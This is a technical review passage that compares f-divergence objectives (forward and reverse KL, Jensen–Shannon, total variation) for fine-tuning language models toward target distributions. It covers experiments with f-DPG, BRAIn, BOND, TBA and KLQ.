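An f-divergence averages a function of the ratio between two distributions. Let f be a convex function of positive numbers with f(1) = 0. If the target p gives every output some probability, the divergence between the policy π and p is

D_f(π||p) = Σ p(x)·f(π(x)/p(x))

The divergence is zero when π = p and never negative. Choosing f(t) = −log t gives forward KL, f(t) = t·log t gives reverse KL, and f(t) = |1 − t|/2 gives total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average m. Go and colleagues define it as KL(π||m) + KL(p||m), which is twice the usual value.

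The gradient follows from the chain rule. Differentiating f(π(x)/p(x)) produces a factor of 1/p(x), which cancels the p(x) in front:

∇D_f(π||p) = Σ f′(π(x)/p(x))·∇π(x) = E_π[f′(π(x)/p(x))·∇log π(x)]

Samples from the policy are therefore enough to minimize any f-divergence, with −f′(π/p) as the pseudo-reward. Wang, Liu and Liu (2018), in *Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence*, had derived a similar formula, focusing on continuous variables. The f-DPG theorem also covers outputs that the policy can produce but the target rules out, as with every filtered target. For those outputs, f′(t) takes its limiting value as t goes to infinity. The f-DPG paper's pseudocode adds the theorem's gradient to the parameters, but reducing the divergence requires subtracting it.

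The table gives each pseudo-reward with a constant baseline subtracted, so that it equals zero when p = π.

| Divergence | f(t) | Pseudo-reward | Value at p/π = 1,000 | Value at p/π = 1/1,000 | Value at p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | p/π − 1 | 999 | −1.0 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | t·log t | log(p/π) | 6.9 | −6.9 | −∞ |
| Total variation | abs(1 − t)/2 | 0.5 if p > π, −0.5 if p < π | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
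| Jensen–Shannon | t·log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | log((1 + p/π)/2) | 6.2 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Forward KL gives extreme pseudo-rewards to neglected outputs, and reverse KL gives them to outputs that the target makes very unlikely. Jensen–Shannon avoids both extremes, because its pseudo-reward grows only logarithmically for neglected outputs and never falls below −0.69. Total variation's pseudo-reward depends only on whether p or π is larger, so no single output can dominate a batch. Its drawback is that the pseudo-reward stays at 0.5 or −0.5 however close π gets to p, whereas the other three shrink toward zero.

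With a tilted target p, the reverse-KL pseudo-reward log(p/π) equals the penalized reward r − β·log(π/a) divided by β, up to a constant. The reverse-KL version of f-DPG is therefore KL-penalized RL, with a plain policy gradient instead of PPO. It has no clipping, no learned value function and no controller that adjusts β, so the preset drift that complicated the earlier PPO results does not affect it. These differences also mean that PPO may not share its failures.

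Go and colleagues ran experiments on thirteen tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and texts of up to 40 tokens. They tuned the hyperparameters on forward KL, the method they hoped to improve on, and reused them for the other three divergences, so any advantage from tuning went to forward KL. They also scored every policy by all four divergences where these were finite, so no method was judged only by its own objective.

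### A sentiment reward and four rare words

In the sentiment task, a classifier gave each text a probability φ(x) of being positive. The reward was log φ(x) and β was 0.1, which makes the tilted target proportional to a(x)·φ(x)¹⁰. A text with φ = 0.9 keeps 35% of its original weight before normalization, and one with φ = 0.5 keeps 0.1%. The target is close to a filter for positive texts, but it doesn't remove any text completely, so reverse KL remains finite.

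Training with reverse KL gave the highest sentiment score and by far the lowest reverse KL to the target, but it did not reduce the other three divergences. It also produced the model that drifted furthest from GPT-2 and had the lowest entropy. The other variants reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. Go and colleagues attribute the narrowing under reverse KL to large negative pseudo-rewards. These appear at the start of training, when a text with φ = 0.06 has a reward term r/β of −28, compared with 0 for a text the classifier is sure is positive. The standard deviation of the pseudo-reward also spiked at that stage.

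Each task in the second group required texts to contain a particular word: "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" or "WikiLeaks". GPT-2 writes these words in roughly 1,000, 600, 60 and 8 of every million texts, respectively. Go and colleagues used both a filtered target and a tilted target with a reward of 1 for texts containing the word. They left reverse KL out of the filtered version, where it is infinite.

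The next table gives text statistics for both groups of tasks. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the texts are to a separate small language model, and a low value usually indicates fluent text.

| Divergence | Sentiment: entropy | Sentiment: Self-BLEU-5 | Sentiment: perplexity | Words: satisfaction | Words: Self-BLEU-5 | Words: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159.1 | 0.62 | 58.9 | 45% | 0.66 | 90.6 |
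| Total variation | 157.6 | 0.65 | 59.5 | 60% | 0.67 | 80.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 158.0 | 0.64 | 59.7 | 66% | 0.67 | 79.5 |
| Reverse KL | 151.0 | 0.70 | 53.2 | 60% | 0.66 | 79.5 |

On sentiment, the texts from reverse KL resemble each other more but are individually more fluent, which fits a policy that has learned only part of the target. The Self-BLEU gap is at least five times the reported spread of 0.01, but the entropy gap of about 7 is smaller than its spread of 8 to 10. The printed samples suggest that this narrowing made the texts more reliably positive. All six texts from reverse KL have a sentiment score of 1.00, while three of the six from Jensen–Shannon score 0.06 or less. Six texts are too few to establish a rate, but such negative texts should be extremely rare under this target.

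On the word tasks, forward KL did worse than every other variant, even when Go and colleagues measured the results by forward KL. Their estimates rely on importance sampling, which can be unreliable for very rare words, but the satisfaction rates support the same conclusion. Reverse KL again tended to have lower entropy per token, but its samples were no less varied as measured by Self-BLEU.

A policy that fits a tilted target well should satisfy the constraint about as often as the target does, which is less than 100% of the time. If the word tasks also used β = 0.1, their tilted targets contain the required word in 96%, 93%, 57% and 15% of texts, from the most common word to the rarest, for an average of 65%. On that assumption, Jensen–Shannon's 66% is about right, and forward KL's 45% is clearly too low.

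Go and colleagues suspect that forward KL fell behind because its pseudo-reward varies so much. The standard deviations they plot are only rough evidence for this, since the pseudo-rewards have different scales. Total variation's standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, while forward KL's starts at about 350 for the filtered "WikiLeaks" target. The scale matters little because the optimizer, Adam, largely cancels it.

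At the first step, the divergences that work with the filtered target all have the same signal-to-noise ratio. The policy still equals the reference model, so p/π is 1/Z for every text with the word and 0 for every other text. Subtracting the average turns any two-valued pseudo-reward into a multiple of b(x) − Z, so all the variants push the policy in the same direction. The difference must develop later, as the policy learns some texts with the word faster than others. If a text containing "WikiLeaks" has not yet risen in probability, its forward-KL weight is still about 125,000, while its Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward is about 11.

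### Balanced collections and conditional tasks

Two tasks set target averages for a whole collection of texts. One started with a GPT-2 model trained on biographies and required all of its texts to contain a science word and half to contain more female than male pronouns. Forward KL gave the worst results. Reverse KL gave the best and came closest to the science requirement, though apparently with some loss of entropy.

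The other task concerned "regard", a classifier's score for how favorably a text portrays a group. GPT-2's average was 0.568 when the prompt was about Christians and 0.385 when it was about Muslims, a ratio of 1 to 0.677. Go and colleagues set 0.568 as the target average for texts about Muslims. After training, the ratio averaged 1 to 0.801. If the score for Christians stayed at 0.568, the new score for Muslims was about 0.455, so training closed less than two-fifths of the gap.

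Total variation did poorly on this task because the original model was already near the target, where the fixed pseudo-rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 produce noisy updates. Their size doesn't depend on how far the model is from the target, which helps with rare words but hurts when only a small correction is needed.

For summarization, Go and colleagues reused the T5-small named-entity task. Jensen–Shannon got closer to the filtered target than forward KL. As in the earlier study, training also made the summaries overlap more with human-written ones. Results were similar for generating compilable Python code with GPT-Neo. Both tasks have filtered targets, so neither allows a comparison with KL-penalized RL.

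### A target that the model can represent

In most of these tasks, GPT-2 probably could not match the target exactly, so different divergences could have different optima. To remove that possibility, Go and colleagues used the original 117-million-parameter GPT-2 as the target. The policy had the same architecture, so an exact match was known to be possible. It started from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on IMDB movie reviews, and training had to undo that fine-tuning.

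Training with forward KL still fell behind. Averaged over three random seeds, the policy slowly approached the target as measured by forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, but moved away from it as measured by total variation. The other variants improved quickly and steadily on these measures. Noisy gradients can explain the lag better than limited capacity, since the policy could represent the target. GPT-2 writes news and many other kinds of text that a model of movie reviews almost never produces, so those texts receive enormous weights when they do appear.

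The lag probably comes from how DPG estimates the forward-KL gradient, not from forward KL as an objective. Because this target was itself a language model, Go and colleagues could have tested this explanation by generating texts from the target and training on them directly, which needs no importance weights.

The model trained with reverse KL lost much of its entropy at first, then recovered and eventually converged on the target. The early drop shows that training can reduce variety along the way even when the optimum is the full target. Go and colleagues attribute the recovery to the model's ability to represent the target. That is plausible, but this target also lacks the sentiment target's reward, which makes whole classes of text almost impossible. The run was also longer, at 8,000 epochs against 1,000 for sentiment, though with smaller batches. A longer sentiment run, or a run with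 a target that is equally sharp but that the model can represent, would help to separate these explanations.

The ablation also tested the model on an unrelated task, summarizing news articles when given the cue "TL;DR:". Fine-tuning on movie reviews had damaged this ability. Matching GPT-2's distribution restored much of it, although f-DPG used neither the articles nor their summaries.

### Whether larger batches are enough

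If noise is the problem, a larger batch should help. For "amazing" with a tilted target, Go and colleagues compared their usual batch of 258 texts with one of 2,048. Forward KL was less noisy with the larger batch but still did worse than the other divergences. An eightfold increase reduces the standard error only by a factor of 2.8, so noise may still have been important.

Larger batches did remove the gap on one task in *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (da Silva, de Souza da Silva and Mesquita, 2024). GFlowNets are networks that build an object step by step and learn to produce each object with probability proportional to a given score. On artificial sequences, forward KL ended with an average error of 0.23 and reverse KL with 0.16, but the difference disappeared with larger batches. On mixtures of Gaussian distributions, forward KL was much better, with an error of 0.09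 against 0.31. The experiments also used baselines and related corrections to reduce gradient noise, and their targets were far simpler than a distribution over English text.

Research on Bayesian inference suggests that complex targets may cause more trouble. Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, fitted simple distributions to correlated Gaussians with up to 50 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, forward-KL gradients became noisier and more biased, while reverse-KL gradients changed little. The weights had a long upper tail, so most batches missed the rare, very large ones, and the batch average was usually too low even when the estimator was unbiased in theory. Dhaka and colleagues recommend reverse KL for high-dimensional targets because it is the easiest to optimize.

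### What remains of the case for covering all modes

The usual argument for forward KL is that it penalizes a policy for missing any part of the target. This argument applies to the optimum, and the f-DPG experiments show that noisy training may stop far short of it. They also show that other divergences can avoid the narrowing seen with reverse KL. On sentiment, total variation and Jensen–Shannon kept nearly as much entropy as forward KL and fitted the target at least as well by most measures.

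A small example shows why the optimum still matters. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers five outputs, of which the first three are valid. The reference probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so the filtered target is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). Suppose that the only policies available are these two:

| | Valid outputs | Total variation from the filtered target |
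|---|---|---|
| Broad policy: (0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042) | 93% | 0.07 |
| Narrow policy: (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01) | 98% | 0.54 |

The narrow policy's reward is 0.05 higher than the broad policy's, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.78 higher. It therefore scores better under KL-penalized RL whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. The broad policy has a much lower forward KL to the filtered target, 0.07 compared with 0.91. Dymetman, one of the developers of f-DPG, argues that the same trade-off arises in real models. When no available policy matches the target, lowering β gives small gains in validity more weight than variety. The example proves that this can happen, but how often it happens in large models depends on which policies they can represent.

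Go and colleagues describe a trade-off between reward and diversity. Reverse KL gave high reward and low diversity, forward KL gave the opposite, and Jensen–Shannon was among the best compromises in every experiment. But part of forward KL's diversity may reflect slow training, since a policy that has changed little from the reference model also has low reward and high diversity. Comparing the variants at equal reward, or after each has stopped improving, would show how much diversity comes from the divergence itself. Jensen–Shannon's advantage over forward KL is better supported, since it also appears in the measured distance to the target.

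Some experiments change the divergence in the penalty instead of the divergence used to fit a fixed target. They address a different question because, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out, changing the penalty also changes the target. In one such experiment, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward-KL one for mathematics on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Other examples are the small experiments with f-DPO, a preference-training method, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes as favoring Jensen–Shannon divergence.

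### From 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters

Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with GPT-2 models of increasing size, up to 1.5 billion parameters, to see whether the differences would disappear in larger models. Sentiment scores rose steadily with size, but the four divergences stayed in broadly the same order for both reward and entropy. They concluded from this trend that their findings would probably hold for even larger models.

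The trend supports a narrower conclusion because it comes from one task and one model family, over a thirteenfold range of sizes, and it measures reward and entropy, not distance from the target. The scaling test also did not repeat the rare-word tasks, where forward KL fell furthest behind, so it provides little evidence about whether that problem persists at larger sizes.

Besides differing in size, later models often produce much longer outputs. A forward-KL weight is a product of one probability ratio per token, so its noise can grow exponentially with length. Suppose that the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that their sum is roughly normal. The weight then has an average of 1 for both a 40-token text and a 1,000-token text, but its standard deviation rises from about 2 to about 500 million. Reverse KL uses the logarithm of the weight,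 whose standard deviation rises only from 1.3 to 6.3.

Token ratios in real text aren't independent, and capping the weights limits the harm from very large ones. Kruszewski and colleagues later trained a 7-billion-parameter model on responses of up to 1,024 tokens. They found that without a cap, α-DPG was unstable when α was about 0.5 or lower, the half of the range nearer to forward KL.

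## Comparisons with learned reward models

Chatbot developers usually train a model on scores from a reward model and rarely need it to use a particular word. Under the standard Bradley–Terry assumption, the odds that people prefer answer x to answer y are exp(r(x) − r(y)), so the odds favor an answer that scores two points higher by 7.4 to 1. With β = 1, the tilted target multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by the same factor.

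Five studies from 2024 and 2025 tested parts of the comparison between distribution matching and KL-penalized RL with learned rewards. None compared DPG with a well-tuned PPO using a preference reward model and a policy of at least 7 billion parameters. The study that compares DPG with PPO directly uses small models and classifiers, and the studies with policies of that size don't include PPO.

### DPG and PPO measured by both KL divergences

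The direct comparison comes from Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their method keeps a pool of partial texts as the model writes, copying those that a learned "twist function" scores highly and dropping the others. The twist function can also guide the model's choice of each next word without the pool. Zhao and colleagues compared samplers of this second kind with samplers trained by DPG and PPO, all with the same target distribution.

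The comparison used three tasks. In the first, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories had to generate 20 tokens that a classifier would judge toxic. In the second, GPT-2 Medium had to continue "I bought this" with 10 tokens of a one-star review. In the third, an infilling task, the story model had to generate 15 tokens that led into a given 10-token continuation.

In the first two tasks, the target was a(x)·φ(x), where φ(x) is the classifier's probability for the desired label. This is the tilted target for a reward of log φ(x) with β = 1. It favors high values of φ(x) much less strongly than the sentiment target of Go and colleagues, which used the tenth power of φ.

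A target close to the original model also makes accurate measurement possible. Zhao and colleagues drew exact samples from the target by generating texts from the original model and keeping each with probability φ(x). They estimated forward KL from 2,000 of these samples, which avoided the importance weights that had produced an impossible value of 0.00 for PPO on GPT-2. The table shows averages, with 95% confidence intervals where the study gives them. Lower values are better.

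| Task | DPG: reverse KL | PPO: reverse KL | DPG: forward KL | PPO: forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 1.09 ± 0.05 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.12 ± 0.03 | 1.32 ± 0.04 |
| One-star reviews | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.31 | 0.57 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.20 |
| Infilling | 13.27 ± 0.44 | 19.37 ± 0.41 | 4.90 ± 0.03 | 14.07 ± 0.50 |

For toxic stories, each method did slightly better on the divergence it minimizes. For reviews, DPG did better on both divergences, although PPO's wide intervals suggest that some of its five runs went much worse than others.

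In the infilling experiment, DPG had access to exact samples from the target distribution. When the model writes a 25-token story, the first 15 tokens are an exact sample from the target distribution given the last 10. DPG could train on these samples directly, without importance weights, while PPO learned only from its own attempts. The large gap between them therefore shows how useful exact samples are, but it is weaker evidence about DPG in its usual form, where no exact samples are available.

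Zhao and colleagues gave both methods the same number of texts and searched over learning rates for each. PPO took four gradient steps on every batch, a number they did not tune. In the toxicity and review tasks, a run used 2,048 batches of 100 texts, and every experiment ran on one GPU in at most nine hours. Each method kept the original model's weights fixed and trained an additional network to adjust its word probabilities. On reviews, the best twist function beat both DPG and PPO, with a reverse KL of 0.55 and a forward KL of 0.47.

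These are the most careful measurements of how well DPG and PPO fit a shared target, and they do not show PPO collapsing. But the texts are at most 20 tokens long, which limits how extreme DPG's importance weights can become.

### Self-normalized weights on summaries and dialogue

In *BRAIn*, Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) applied distribution matching to a 7-billion-parameter model, using a preference reward model. They say DPG is rarely used to train on human preferences because its gradient has high variance, and they argue that the Z baseline of Korbak and colleagues does not reduce that variance enough.

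Their method, BRAIn, draws n answers to the same prompt from a proposal distribution q, an earlier copy of the policy. Each answer gets two weights:

α(x) = a(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/q(x) and b(x) = π(x)/q(x)

The first weight increases with the answer's probability under the target, and the second with its probability under the policy. BRAIn divides each weight by its sum over the n answers, then multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the difference between the two normalized weights. The partition function cancels out, so BRAIn doesn't have to estimate it. Every multiplier lies between −1 and 1, and the multipliers for a prompt sum to zero.

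The earlier three-output example shows the effect. Its target was (0.356, 0.483, 0.161), and the later policy, (0.42, 0.57, 0.01), had almost stopped producing the third output. Suppose q = π and n = 32. About 72% of batches don't contain the third output, and in those batches BRAIn makes almost no change because the other two outputs are already in the right proportion to each other. If the third output appears once, its multiplier in BRAIn is 0.35, compared with 15.1/32 = 0.47 in DPG with the Z baseline.

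Averaged over all batches, the third output contributes about 0.10 to the update under BRAIn and 0.15 under the exact forward-KL gradient with the Z baseline, so BRAIn's steadier update has about a third less pull toward the lost output. Pandey and colleagues prove that the update is still the exact gradient of another divergence, the average KL between the two sets of normalized weights. That divergence is zero only when the policy equals the target.

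BRAIn was tested on two tasks. The first was summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, starting from an openly released summarization model. The second was continuing conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, with Llama-7B as the policy and a reward model based on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Training changed only small adapter matrices added to each model and lasted 10,000 steps, with four prompts and 32 answers per prompt in each batch.

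The baselines are direct preference optimization (DPO) and two methods derived from it. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers and has the same tilted target as KL-penalized RL. The DPO baseline uses the human-labeled pairs. In DPO-sft, the starting model generates the pairs and the reward model labels them. RSO also uses the reward model to label pairs, but selects the answers so that they resemble samples from the target. The table shows how often each method's answer beat the dataset's reference answer, as judged by the training reward model or by a separate language model, Mixtral-8x7B.

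| Method | Dialogue: reward model | Dialogue: Mixtral | Summaries: reward model | Summaries: Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.6% | 67.0% | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| DPO-sft | 87.4% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 60.6% |
| RSO | 84.6% | 67.2% | 91.2% | 60.4% |
| BRAIn | 95.4% | 74.4% | 95.2% | 64.7% |

Mixtral's judgments are better evidence than the training reward model's scores, because BRAIn did not train on them. On dialogue, DPO-sft scored 33 points higher than DPO when judged by the training reward model, but no higher when judged by Mixtral. By Mixtral's judgments, BRAIn led the best baseline by seven points on dialogue and four on summaries, with 95% intervals of at most 1.3 points either way. By the training reward model, it led by eight and four points. GPT-4 also compared the methods directly on 500 prompts per task. On dialogue, it preferred BRAIn in 44% of cases and DPO in 21%. On summaries,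 it preferred BRAIn in 42% and DPO in 38%, a gap within the margin of error of about eight points.

The ablation by Pandey and colleagues is the closest any of the five studies comes to testing DPG on a 7-billion-parameter model with a preference reward model. In one run they removed the baseline's self-normalization, and in another they removed the whole baseline. Judged by the training reward model, the win rate fell from 95.4% to 59.1% and 58.3%, respectively, on dialogue, and from 95.2% to 61.4% and 61.1% on summaries. A baseline without self-normalization therefore added almost nothing here, although the Z baseline had clearly helped GPT-2 with small batches. But the study reports only one learning rate for all its methods, and a weaker update might have needed a different one.

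A second series of runs, on dialogue, changed DPO-sft into BRAIn one step at a time. Weighting both answers in a pair in proportion to exp(r/β), instead of putting all the weight on the winner, raised the Mixtral win rate from about 67% to 69%. Comparing all 32 answers at once raised it to 74%. Updating the proposal distribution during training then added only half a percentage point. Most of the gain over DPO-sft therefore came from using the reward model's scores on many answers together. In separate runs, the benefit of additional answers leveled off at about eight per prompt.

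BRAIn's nominal penalty strength was β = 1, but Pandey and colleagues averaged each answer's log-probability over its tokens. If this averaging applies throughout the weights, the policy matches the target when log(π(x)/a(x)) equals the reward times the answer's length, plus a normalizing term. For 50-token answers, that corresponds to a very sharp ordinary tilted target, with β = 0.02.

Differences in sharpness make single win rates hard to compare, so the study also plots reward against drift from the starting model for a range of penalty strengths (β). At equal drift, BRAIn had much higher reward than DPO-sft, and DPO-sft did not reach BRAIn's highest reward even at the smallest β tested. The experiments show that lower variance can make forward-KL training competitive with DPO, but they did not include a PPO baseline or measure diversity.

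### The best of n answers as a target

A developer can also improve a model's answers without training it, by generating n answers and returning the one with the highest reward. This is expensive to do for every user, so Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trained a model to produce the same distribution from a single attempt. If no two answers have the same reward and each is individually unlikely, that distribution is approximately

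p(x) = n·a(x)·F(x)^(n−1)

where F(x) is the share of the reference model's answers that score below x. With n = 8, the very best answers become eight times as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile 3.8 times as likely, and a median answer one-sixteenth as likely. The result is a tilted target with log F(x) as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Only the ranking of answers matters, so rescaling the reward model's scores changes nothing. The drift from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.20 for n = 8.

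The best-of-n distribution is easier to sample exactly than most tilted targets, because each sample takes only n generations. Minimizing forward KL then needs no importance weights and becomes ordinary supervised training on the winning answers. Reverse KL still needs an estimate of F(x), which BOND (best-of-n distillation) obtains by comparing each answer with others from the reference model. BOND minimizes a weighted average of the two divergences.

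Sessa and colleagues first compared forward KL, reverse KL and an equal mixture on news summarization. The policy was a T5 model, and the reward model checked whether the article supported the summary. With n = 8, the mixture reduced both divergences. It also raised the summaries' reward rank about as much as reverse KL did, and more than forward KL did.

Go and colleagues suspected that noisy importance weights explained the results on GPT-2. BOND's forward-KL training used no importance weights, yet it still gained reward more slowly than reverse-KL training. So removing that noise is not enough to make forward KL match reverse KL on reward, at least within the length of these runs. Similarly, GPT-2 fell short of its constraint when Khalifa and colleagues trained it on exact samples.

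For larger models, the researchers used J-BOND, a version that needs less compute. It repeatedly trains the policy toward the best of two answers from an "anchor", a model whose weights are a slowly moving average of the policy's. In the ideal case, ten rounds of best-of-two amount to best-of-1,024. The target therefore keeps moving away from the reference model for as long as training continues.

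"BOND: Aligning LLMs with Best-of-N Distillation" compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on Gemma 7B, using conversational prompts and a large reward model. REINFORCE used the usual KL penalty, with β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward than any of the REINFORCE runs at a given KL divergence from the reference model. The paper shows this result in plots and gives no win rates for the comparison or measure of diversity. It left out PPO because simpler policy-gradient methods had outperformed it in earlier work.

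J-BOND's advantage here must come from how well each method trains, not from a better target. No policy can have a higher average reward than the tilted target with the same drift, because it would then score higher on the penalized objective than that objective's optimum. The REINFORCE runs must therefore have fallen short of the best reward available at their drift.

Several features of J-BOND could explain the better training. It generated three answers per prompt, one from the policy and two from the anchor, while REINFORCE generated two. Its anchor was also a moving average of the policy's weights. When Sessa and colleagues instead used an anchor reset every 50 steps, the reward rose just as fast but the drift was significantly larger. Averaging alone thus improves the trade-off between reward and drift, and the REINFORCE baseline didn't use averaging. Adding a moving anchor to REINFORCE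 would show how much of the gap remains.

### Trajectory balance against PPO on summaries

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO with TBA, a different way of fitting the tilted target, on a human-preference task. TBA uses the trajectory-balance loss, which penalizes the squared difference between the log-probabilities under the policy and the target. This loss accepts samples from any source, so some GPUs can generate answers continuously while another trains on stored answers without waiting for new ones.

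The task was again summarizing Reddit posts. The policy was Pythia-410M, and the reward model came from the same family. A separate reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the summaries in place of human judges. Bartoldson and colleagues took the baseline results from an earlier study. One baseline, RLOO, is a form of REINFORCE that subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Another, online DPO, applies DPO to pairs of answers that the model generates during training. Perplexity approximates drift, and lower is better.

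| Method | Win rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| Online DPO | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| RLOO | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| TBA | 0.86 | 1.13 |

TBA and PPO have equal win rates, and their perplexities differ by 0.01, with no margin of error given for either. This is better described as a tie, although Bartoldson and colleagues say TBA dominates the baselines. TBA's own settings made a much larger difference. Raising the chance of training on recent samples from 40% to 50% increased the win rate from 0.67 to 0.82. TBA also used about 20 answers per prompt to reduce the variance of its gradient, while methods such as RLOO typically use four.

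TBA's clearest gain was in speed. On four A100 GPUs, with three generating answers and one training, it finished about five times as fast as an online DPO system already optimized for speed. The speedup comes from running generation and training in parallel, and the loss helps because it tolerates old samples.

Diversity is reported only for a second task, finding prompts that provoke harmful answers from another model. The baseline in the next table also used trajectory balance, but it alternated between generating and training on one GPU. Diversity is the average cosine distance between prompts, and success is the share of prompts that drew a toxic response. GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time.

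| Attacking model | System | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Baseline | 1 | 11.9 | 12 | 0.65 | 96.6% |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 4 | 1.7 | 7 | 0.42 | 94.5% |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 64 | 2.9 | 186 | 0.49 | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Baseline | 1 | 37.4 | 37 | 0.32 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | TBA | 8 | 5.7 | 46 | 0.35 | 98.1% |

On GPT-2, TBA's prompts were much less varied than the slower system's, even when TBA used 64 GPUs and about 16 times the total computing time. With Llama, they were slightly more varied. Both systems fit a reward-tilted distribution with the same loss, so a diversity-seeking objective evidently doesn't determine how much diversity a run produces. Diversity also depends on which samples are stored. With Llama, letting TBA keep more old samples raised diversity to 0.37 and lowered success to 94.8%.

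### How much the optimizer alone changes

BRAIn, BOND and TBA each changed several things besides the objective. A useful check is to keep the KL-penalized objective and replace only PPO, as Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, did. Their method, KLQ, learns to predict the final penalized reward of each possible next token. The policy is built into the prediction, as

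Q(s, t) = β·log(π(t|s)/a(t|s)) + V(s)

where s is the text so far, t is the next token and V(s) is a learned estimate of how well the text will turn out. Training the prediction therefore trains the policy too, without a separate policy-gradient step.

The experiments comparing KLQ with PPO trained Pythia-1B on the TL;DR and Anthropic dialogue datasets, with reward models based on Pythia-1B and GPT-2 Large. Each run covered 75,000 answers and took about five hours on four A100 GPUs. KLQ used the default settings of a widely used PPO implementation, which its developers had already tuned for PPO. Across a range of penalty strengths, the two methods reached nearly the same reward at a given drift. The remaining differences looked like noise, and reward did not rise steadily as drift increased.

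GPT-4o mini nevertheless preferred KLQ's answers at every penalty strength on both datasets. This evidence is weak because each comparison used only 32 prompts. GPT-4o mini judged each pair of answers in both orders, but even if all 64 judgments were independent, an 80% interval around an even result would run from 42% to 58%. If the preference is real, changing the optimizer can affect judged quality even when reward and drift stay the same, which could also explain some of BRAIn's advantage over DPO.

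The match between PPO and KLQ in reward and drift is reassuring about PPO, but the two methods are closely related. Brown and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the KLQ update is equivalent to a form of PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty toward the previous policy. Agreement between such similar methods doesn't rule out larger differences between PPO and REINFORCE, or between either of them and DPG.

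Because these runs were noisy, the missing comparison at 7 billion parameters would also need repeated runs, along with a range of penalty strengths for PPO. BOND's target would suit that comparison because it can be sampled exactly. Most tilted targets built from a reward model can't be sampled exactly and efficiently, which makes forward KL hard to measure. With a best-of-eight target, 2,000 exact samples for a prompt would take 16,000 generations. Researchers could then measure forward and reverse KL for DPG and PPO, as Zhao and colleagues did on small models.

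## Theorem proving in Lean with a proof checker as reward

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The reward can therefore be based on whether a proof is valid, rather than on a reward model's estimate of what people would prefer. Someone who needs one valid proof can sample 256 attempts from a model and keep any that pass, so a model that tries many approaches can be more useful than one that repeats the same approach. This makes theorem proving a good test of whether distribution matching preserves useful variety.

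Kruszewski and colleagues ran this test on a 7-billion-parameter model and called their approach distributional matching with verifiable rewards. For each theorem, the target is the filtered distribution, with Lean's checker as the yes/no test. The study has two versions, one from December 2025 and a later one for ICLR 2026. They differ in how the researchers estimated Z and in many of the scores, which gives a rough idea of how much the results vary between runs.

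### The limit as β goes to zero

Let the reward b(x) be 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. The tilted target then gives valid proofs a score of a(x)·exp(1/β) and invalid ones a score of a(x). Multiplying every score by exp(−1/β) leaves the probabilities unchanged. With Z as the share of the reference model's attempts that are valid, and ε = exp(−1/β)·(1 − Z), the tilted target becomes

p(x) = a(x)/(Z + ε) for valid proofs

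p(x) = a(x)·exp(−1/β)/(Z + ε) for invalid ones

As β goes to zero, so does ε. The probability of each valid proof x then approaches a(x)/Z and that of each invalid attempt approaches zero, so the tilted target approaches the filtered target. The total variation distance between the two targets is ε/(Z + ε), which is also the share of invalid attempts in the tilted target. How small β must be depends on the theorem. If the reference model succeeds in 1% of attempts, 64% of the tilted target is still invalid at β = 0.25, but only 0.4% is at β = 0.1.

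The gradient behaves differently. Up to a constant factor, reducing the reverse KL to the tilted target moves the policy in the direction

E_π[(b(x) − β·log(π(x)/a(x)))·∇log π(x)]

At β = 0, only b(x) remains in the inner brackets, so this is REINFORCE with validity as the reward. Every distribution over valid proofs is then optimal, whereas for any β > 0 the only optimum is the tilted target for that β.

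A very small β is not much better in practice. Suppose the reference model gives two valid proofs probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, so the filtered target gives them 0.75 and 0.25. At β = 0.01, a policy that always returns the more likely proof scores only 0.003 less on the penalized objective than the filtered target. A rise of 0.3 percentage points in validity would therefore offset the loss of the other proof. Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of diversity, although other researchers blame the target.

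### A family of divergences between the two KLs

To vary the divergence gradually, they use the α-divergence, which for α between 0 and 1 is

D_α(π, p) = (1 − Σ π(x)^α·p(x)^(1−α)) / (α·(1 − α))

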